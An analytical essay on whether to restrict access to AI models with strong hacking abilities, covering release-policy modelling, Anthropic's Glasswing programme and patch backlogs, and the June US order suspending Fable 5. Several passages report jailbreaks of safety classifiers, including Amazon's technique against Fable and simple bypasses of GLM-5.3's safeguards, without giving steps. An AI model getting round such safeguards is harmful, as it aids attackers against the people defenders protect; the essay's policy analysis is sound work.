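The fraction at the start is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The rest is the chance that either the defender or an attacker finishes before the window closes.

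Suppose attackers wait 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models, and the window is six months. In yearly terms, λ is about 2.18 and τ is 0.5. If defenders take three months on average, μ is 4. The fraction is then 4/6.18, or 0.65, and the rest of the formula comes to 0.95, so the chance of success is about 0.62. If defenders take a year on average, μ is 1 and the chance falls to about 0.25. The table also covers both ends of AISI's range.

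| Attackers' average wait | Defenders take 3 months on average | Defenders take 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 5.5 months | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 7 months | 0.66 | 0.27 |

A particular attacker might have a substitute earlier than the lag suggests, or take longer to use one, so these figures are not a forecast.

Still, in this calculation a longer window helps much less than faster defenders do. Doubling the window to a year raises the chance of success only from 0.62 to 0.65, because attackers will probably have a substitute by then. If the window stays at six months but defenders need an average of six weeks instead of three months, the chance rises to 0.78. In Commey's own example of a nearly useless window, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then has a 0.11 chance of success, and a permanent one would have about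 the same chance.

The formula covers only defenders who get early access. If they run half of the vulnerable systems, a success rate of 0.62 means that about 31% of all vulnerable systems are protected in time. An attacker can still target the other 69%.

Assuming a constant rate may also understate how much the window helps defenders. Under that assumption, attackers with an average wait of 5.5 months have a 17% chance of finding a substitute in the first month, and the same chance in each later month if they are still looking. Yet open-weight developers took several months to match Mythos Preview, because they had to train a model first. If attackers instead had to wait for a release exactly 5.5 months after the start, defenders who needed three months on average would succeed 84% of the time, and those who needed a year 37% of the time. Most attackers are probably closer to this second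 case. The constant rate suits theft better, since a thief might succeed on any day.

### How often each release policy comes out ahead

Commey combines these pieces to compare four policies:

- controlled access, in which the laboratory keeps the model on its own machines or admits only approved users
- a defender-first window, followed by publication of the weights
- immediate publication of the weights with safeguards
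- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

He adds up the benefits of each policy and subtracts the harm. The benefits of openness include privacy, competition and not depending on one provider. The harm includes a separate penalty for publishing weights, which nobody can take back.

In a simplified version of the model, the case for open release gets stronger as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, and above a certain rate open release can become better than controlled access. But such a rate may not exist. If opportunists would do enough damage, or if the permanent losses from publication are large enough, controlled access remains better even when sophisticated attackers already have everything they need.

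In the full version, no policy is always best. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, such as substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of defenders. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations he chose to test, not the probability that each policy is right.

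The shares depend heavily on the input ranges he allows. Controlled access came out best only 7.7% of the time when he narrowed every range and 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%. Someone could justify recommending either policy by choosing different bounds, without changing the equations.

The comparison is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5% of the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of the quarter with the most. The speed of sophisticated attackers mattered less. Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3% of the quarter of cases where those attackers were slowest and in 12.9% of the quarter where they were fastest. People who argue about whether China or a criminal gang will get the capability anyway may therefore be focusing on one of the less important inputs,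 and they would learn more from finding out how much harm opportunists would do.

The share for controlled access also depended heavily on the benefits of openness, falling from 31.5% to 6.5% as Commey increased them. He always gave open release larger benefits than controlled access, except in one extreme case where they were equal, and he calls this ordering the model's most consequential structural assumption. The frequent success of safeguarded publication therefore depends partly on his assumptions about these benefits.

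It also depends on safeguards that anyone with a copy can remove. In his main example, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. The idea is sound, because a safeguard that a skilled criminal removes in an afternoon may still stop a casual one. But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. If opportunists can easily learn those techniques, the real deterrent effect could be much smaller. But some opportunists will never try to get around a refusal, so we can't get the missing figure from this result either.

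Commey describes the model's main inputs as illustrative, and none is estimated from data, including the releases and incidents he discusses. In his main example, sophisticated attackers wait more than a year for a substitute, whereas in 2026 open-weight models caught up on cyber tasks in about half that time. The best window in his example lasts 1.72 years, but he warns against taking this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

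He also treats a substitute as something a group either has or lacks. In practice, a cheaper model may be good enough to find flaws but not to carry an attack through a whole network, as AISI found with GLM-5.2. A restriction could then fail to delay one part of an attack but still delay another.

Better estimates would require records that hardly anyone keeps. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long each group takes to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection, how many attackers would gain the capability only through public release, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

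## What have defenders done with the time that restriction bought?

Commey wrote that nobody had measured how long defenders need to turn access to a model into working protection. Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the first large set of relevant figures. They suggest that defenders found serious flaws far faster than they could repair them, except where the people who found the flaws also owned the code.

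### Two ways to lengthen an adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when the capability is widely available. Developers and governments can postpone the end by delaying the spread, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can make the buffer begin earlier by forecasting better. Toner mentions trials in which AI companies test how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because the warning was clear.

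If experts recognise in January that a capability is coming and attackers get it in September, defenders have eight months to prepare. A warning in the previous October would give them three more months, and so would a restriction that held until December. The earlier warning has the advantage of not taking a tool away from anyone. But defenders who have only a warning can't use the model to test their own software, and they may not believe the warning. For Mythos, about four months passed between Anthropic's announcement in April and the release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could also build complete exploits.

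Toner wants defenders to do much more with the time than run AI models, such as teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She warns that this may not be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could defeat the strategy if somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer, or if infrastructure operators couldn't overhaul their security in time. She doesn't expect the approach to work as well against loss of control, because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

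### How a provider decides who gets what

In 2025, policy researchers proposed three approaches for models with hacking skills. For a fairly weak model, a developer can promote access, encouraging as many defenders as possible to use it. For a more dangerous one, it can manage access, giving trusted users abilities the public doesn't get. If a model would give an ordinary criminal the hacking ability of a well-funded state, the developer should deny access by default and admit only a few defenders.

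Under this scheme, the developer chooses defenders by how safely they can use the model and how many other people depend on their security. A company that makes an operating system ranks high by both measures. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets but often lack basic security tools, so a strict developer would probably leave them out. The developer can still help them indirectly by admitting the companies that supply their software. Denying access too widely is also dangerous, because an attacker may steal or build a similar model and use it against defenders who have never worked with one.

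To enforce any of these approaches, a provider must know who its customers are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires a government photo ID from individuals, and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their registration details and describe their security work. Anthropic attaches permissions to each approved account, so the same model can answer a question for one customer and refuse it for another.

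Many of the refusals come from classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When the classifiers on Fable 5 flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said in June that this happened in under 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious enough to catch some harmless requests. In its tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody was trying to evade them. Outside hackers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

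A classifier can miss an attack split into many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days so its staff can look for patterns across requests. It can also narrow or withdraw a customer's access when it sees a policy violation.

A provider can also give people a model's results without giving them the model. Since August 2026, some business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This is probably the most promising way to reach organisations that would never pass the vetting,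 though someone there still has to install the repairs.

### From fifty organisations to an application form

Anthropic began by denying access to almost everyone. On 7 April it named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added another 150, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The list stayed short partly for reasons other than caution about misuse. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout, and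 that officials gave a shortage of computing power as one important reason.

When Anthropic announced the expansion on 2 June, it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and called the safeguards robust enough. The safeguards may have been nearly finished by then, but outsiders can hardly tell what standard the company applied.

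Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave everyone the version with the full set of classifiers, Fable, and gave Glasswing members the version without the cybersecurity ones, Mythos. The public could then use nearly all of the model's general ability, and the restriction applied mainly to hacking and biology. (The US government's ban interrupted access to both in June.)

Anthropic kept this split when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but users have to apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Since October, Anthropic has offered three tiers of access for cybersecurity work.

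| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

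Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic forbids certain uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Customers may use the model only on their own organisation's systems or for independent research into flaws, unless they get separate approval to work for clients. Most customers must also let Anthropic keep records of what they do.

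In six months, access to a Mythos model expanded from about fifty organisations to any security professional who has a paid account and passes the checks. Users in the lowest tier still can't use it to develop exploits. By October anyone could download GLM-5.3, so keeping defenders out would have protected much less than it did in April.

Unauthorised users also reached the restricted Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This is less serious than a theft of the weights, since Anthropic can close an account. But a short list of approved users didn't keep everyone else out, and a longer list gives intruders more accounts to target.

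### What the partners found and fixed

The clearest success is Mozilla's Firefox browser. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Opus 4.6. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the same figure in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, but adds that most flaws of this kind are not working exploits.

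By 22 May the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Outsiders can't check how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own product, the fix doesn't appear in Anthropic's public count.

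Anthropic scans open-source software and publishes running totals, so outsiders can count the repairs. A message on a mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall (2026) quotes the totals for 22 May. The latest totals from Anthropic (2026) are for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
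| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between the two dates and maintainers patched about three. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, since Anthropic misses some unannounced repairs and some reports are mistaken or too minor to act on. The November totals also include flaws found by other Claude models, some of them open to the public, so they overstate what restricted access achieved.

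Some critics think the record is worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, puts the number of findings marked as fixed at 217, which makes the share patched only 4%. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected more than half of the 34 published reports about curl.

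KIberblick, a German site that covers AI, checked these criticisms against Anthropic's figures and thought that some held up and others rested on a misreading. One weak point is that VulnCheck compares the number of fixes with all 37,966 findings, although most of those are unreviewed candidates that maintainers can't fix because nobody has reported them.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because attackers could use them. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a short code computed from the details, so that anyone can check later that it hasn't altered them. But the code doesn't help outsiders judge today whether the flaw is serious, so Schneier's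 complaint is still partly justified.

### Why repairs fell behind

Finding a flaw is only the first step in protecting people from it. Somebody must reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a repair that doesn't break something else, and users have to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much easier, but people still had to do most of the other steps.

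The backlog begins before reports reach maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report the rest and partly because some duplicated flaws that others had already reported. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, leaving the checking to people who were already short of time.

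Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already getting a flood of poor AI-written reports before Glasswing began. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. According to the company's May update, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A small project can't keep up that pace for dozens of flaws at once.

Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. They used Opus 4.7, which was publicly available. For much of this work, then, access to a restricted model mattered less than the shortage of people with the time and authority to change the code.

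Anthropic's first round of support did little about this shortage. In April it offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits mainly helped defenders find more flaws. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. In August it announced a $35 million fund for patching and automation, but this too consists of credits, which pay for computing and not for a maintainer's time.

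A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Epoch AI's later work with GLM-5.3 showed that an open-weight model could also turn published fixes into attacks. People who are slow to install a fix may therefore be in more danger just after it comes out than they were before.

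From January 2027, Anthropic will shorten the time it gives maintainers before making a flaw public, which has usually been 90 days. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the wait will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. Shorter deadlines make sense if other people with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But Anthropic also promises in the policy to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them, and with more than 4,000 reports outstanding, it will find it difficult to keep that promise and meet the new deadlines.

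Krikorian sees the shortage of people to repair software as a reason not to shut off access to models, since a shutdown does nothing for the maintainers who need those models. He isn't neutral, because Mozilla benefited from early access, but he is right about the maintainers. But the shortage is also an argument for restriction, because slow repairs make each month of delay more valuable, as long as repairs continue in the meantime. The lead of a few weeks that Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggested suits Mozilla much better than it suits a volunteer with forty unread reports.

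### What the restriction itself contributed

Mozilla's access to Mythos Preview led to 271 repairs to Firefox. These repairs aren't evidence for restricting everyone else's access, because Mozilla would also have had the model in a general release. The restriction's benefit is the damage it prevented attackers from doing before the repairs reached users. Nobody can observe this benefit directly, because it depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

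VulnCheck tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and found evidence of exploitation for only two. The restriction may have kept attackers from finding the others first, but the flaws may also have been unattractive to criminals, or criminals may have had enough older flaws to work with. The figure would be much the same in each case.

Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations in April and another 150 in June. It could make a better comparison possible by publishing how many serious flaws each group had fixed by August and how many break-ins each had suffered. Researchers could then see whether two extra months made a difference. The test would be rough, because the first group included some of the world's largest technology companies, and a repair by Microsoft protects organisations in both groups. Anthropic's records could also show how often attackers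 began to exploit a flaw after Claude found it but before a fix came out. If this almost never happened, even for flaws that went unfixed for months, slow repair would look less dangerous than the backlog suggests.

### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after auditing the software with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media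 UK knew of no mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

Defenders used AI well here. They found the flaws and quickly had fixes ready, and the largest sites had staff who could react the same day. The secrecy about the flaws failed, but that is a different restriction from limiting access to a model. A small business with an unmaintained website could not go offline or update quickly. Five quiet days are also weak evidence that such sites are safe, because WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft issued a fix.

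The case is even weaker evidence on whether restricting models helped. For about two months before the fixes came out, anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.3 and used it to search PHP's public code. If no attacker found the flaws in that time, the reason could be a lack of skill or interest, or luck. To credit the head start defenders had in the spring, one would have to know whether attackers with a model like Mythos would have found these flaws in April.

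### The December cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before announcing them. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit.

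Defenders are better placed than they were with Mythos in one respect, because the repair already exists. Cryptographers had spent years designing "post-quantum" algorithms, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The two companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for these algorithms. People had foreseen a different threat early enough to build a replacement, and it also helps against this one. This is the second of Toner's ways to gain time, and defenders didn't lose access to anything as a result.

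Replacement standards exist, but organisations still have to switch to them. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch forward to the first half of 2027, so even two rich companies that know exactly what is wrong expect to need months. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. Other organisations will probably take longer, and some of their equipment may be impossible to update. If the weaknesses affect message encryption, switching won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

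It is too early to judge whether defenders will use this time well, and nobody knows how much of it they have. Two companies made the discovery independently, which suggests that others can too, and an intelligence service that did so would have strong reason to keep it secret. Withholding the methods slows down anyone who would copy them, but it also leaves most defenders without the detail they need to set priorities. A hospital, for example, can't replace its weakest algorithm first if it doesn't know which one that is.

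## Who should decide on access, and what does restriction cost?

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided who could use its Mythos models, although officials had some influence over how quickly it added users. On 12 June the US Commerce Department took over the decision. Its order, which restricted a model that people were already using, lasted eighteen days.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a US government letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by cutting off every customer's access to both models, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real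 time. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a fuller explanation from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused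 to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only a few minor ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same task. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

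This is good evidence that Amazon's results were harmless, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was harmless. A test with easy flaws can't show how a model would do with hard ones, and the same request might have led Fable to a subtle flaw that Haiku would miss. Anthropic answers that it had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak got past the filters only for requests in that margin, not for dangerous tasks. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government's letter gave no technical details that outsiders could use to check either account.

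Within days, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter from security experts asking the government to lift the order. The reported number of signatories was more than 30 in Defense One (2026), more than 50 in Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*, and more than 100 in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The counts probably differ because people kept signing.

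On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It called these commitments rather than conditions, though the timing suggests a bargain. At first, only the approved American organisations regained access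 to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about readmitting its other partners. Officials therefore still had influence over access to Mythos after their legal order had ended.

### The request to OpenAI

While the order was in force, officials restricted a second company's model without using any legal power. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported that Sam Altman told his staff the government would approve access customer by customer.

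OpenAI complied, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders and should not become the long-term default. It reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and built parts of an attack, but had not produced a complete one by itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, so the delay was probably more than a formality.

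"No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases belonged entirely to the companies. That denial makes an informal request harder to challenge than an order. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government over the Fable order on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company missing from the GPT-5.6 list would have struggled to sue because, by the government's account, OpenAI had drawn up the list voluntarily.

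### Is using a hosted model an export?

Legion argued, among other things, that a person who uses a hosted model does not receive an export. US export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop or use controlled items. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who gives a Chinese colleague the plans for a restricted chip may therefore have exported them to China. The Commerce Department can act quickly by telling a single company in a private letter that it needs a licence. It had previously used such letters mainly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

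Rozenshtein thinks these rules most clearly fit model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But Fable was a hosted model, so its users never received the weights. A rule limited to the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat ordinary use of a model as a release of technology. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department might reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs, even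 though experts can laboriously reconstruct the source code from them. By the same logic, the risk of distillation does not turn ordinary use of a model into a release.

The government has a better argument if it focuses on individual answers. Rozenshtein suggests that when a model writes attack software for someone abroad, the answer itself may be controlled technology. But on this theory, the department could justify blocking every foreign user only by showing that Anthropic's filters failed to catch the dangerous answers, and that was in dispute. The order also named the two models rather than a particular kind of answer.

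The order's breadth was another problem. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian officer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that members of Congress doubted existing law covered it. On balance, the critics have the better case about ordinary use. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which ended the dispute in practice but left the legal question unresolved.

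Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions, because nobody can contain them after publication. Oddly, the department's rules therefore applied to a hosted model, whose provider could still monitor its users and cut them off.

### Who bore the costs

The open letter's signatories worried most about defenders. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, shared that concern, telling SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." How much defenders lost in June depends on which model they had. Fable's classifiers already passed hacking questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, so the public mostly lost a very good programming assistant. The members of Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 itself for two weeks, or longer if they were not on Lutnick's list.

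The restriction also burdened ordinary businesses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that companies may have to find out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which internal tools automatically send requests to a restricted model. Legion called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential". That was probably an exaggeration, since any competitor that relied on Fable lost it on the same day, but a firm that had built its product around the model had no warning.

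Foreign governments and companies learned that Washington could remove an American model overnight. In February, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) had already written that countries developing their own AI systems were often hedging in case the United States restricted access or used their dependence as leverage. After the order, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

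It is harder to show that the order changed what countries did. CNAS (2026) reported that infrastructure such as data centres rose from 62% of new national AI projects in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026, but nearly all of the latter period came before the order. A data centre also doesn't give its owner a leading model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that most allies will stay dependent, with broad access to ordinary American models and selective access to the best ones, on terms that vary by country.

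If Khan is right, the order also made later restrictions less effective. Once a foreign bank or a criminal replaces Claude with a downloaded Chinese model, no provider can monitor their requests.

### Gatekeepers and concentrated power

A company that restricts its own model also decides whose software gets protected first. Reddie describes AI companies as de facto gatekeepers whose commercial incentives don't necessarily match the public's interests. In Fable's first days, for example, Anthropic switched users to a weaker model without telling them when its filters detected an apparent attempt at distillation. AI researchers complained that this hampered open research and misled people. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

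Amazon's role was also awkward, because it had an interest in almost every stage of the decision. It is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and belongs to Project Glasswing. Amazon's report led the government to shut down the model, and Amazon then joined Anthropic in drafting a common standard for judging jailbreaks. Nothing suggests that it acted in bad faith, and safeguards need outside testing.

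Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions concentrate control over AI in a few companies and US agencies, and that officials can use them to punish companies that displease them. The second worry was plausible in June. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as vindicating the break with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes punishment somewhat less likely as the main motive, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

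The Stimson Center also argues that restriction draws money and attention away from repairing weak systems, but its evidence for this is thinner. It cites a proposed $700 million cut to the 2027 budget of the US government's cybersecurity agency, but doesn't show that the money went to restricting AI or that the agency would otherwise have kept it.

Supporters of restriction can reply that releasing a capability to everyone also shifts power, some of it to attackers. A ransomware gang that becomes able to break into any hospital gains power over hospitals, and it is as unelected as the company that built the model. The Stimson Center partly concedes this point when it says that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Even when access to a hosted model is wide, the company that runs it keeps control and can withdraw it. The company gives up that control only by publishing the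 weights, which it cannot undo.

Better procedures could limit the abuse of a restriction while keeping the restriction in place. Days before the June order, Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after a third-party assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The order had neither the assessment nor the protection. Such a process would need published criteria, a reviewer independent of both sides, and a quick appeal.

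Anthropic and its partners have proposed criteria that could serve as a start, scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. An independent reviewer could check that by trying the technique on harder flaws. The reviewer would need a security clearance, because publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers and some evidence about foreign spies has to stay secret.

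The speed of a review matters as much as its fairness. Legion went to court eleven days into an eighteen-day order, and lawsuits usually take months. One solution would be an emergency order that expires after a week or so unless a reviewer confirms it. The government could then act on a Friday evening, as it did in June, but could not leave a mistake in place for long.

### Developer, agency or international body

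| | Information | Accountability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and sees how people use it, but knows less about hostile states | Answers to customers and shareholders, hardly at all to people it refuses | Its own hosted models |
| National agency | Has intelligence about attackers, but needs the developer's help to test models | Answers to courts and legislators if it acts openly | Developers under its jurisdiction |
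| International body | Knows what governments and companies choose to share | Answers to member governments, and is distant from users | Potentially every member's developers |

Developers are best placed to make routine decisions, such as whether a particular security firm should get access to Mythos, because they have the records and can decide within days. But they are badly placed to judge whether their own product is safe enough to sell, especially shortly before a stock market listing, which Anthropic was preparing in June.

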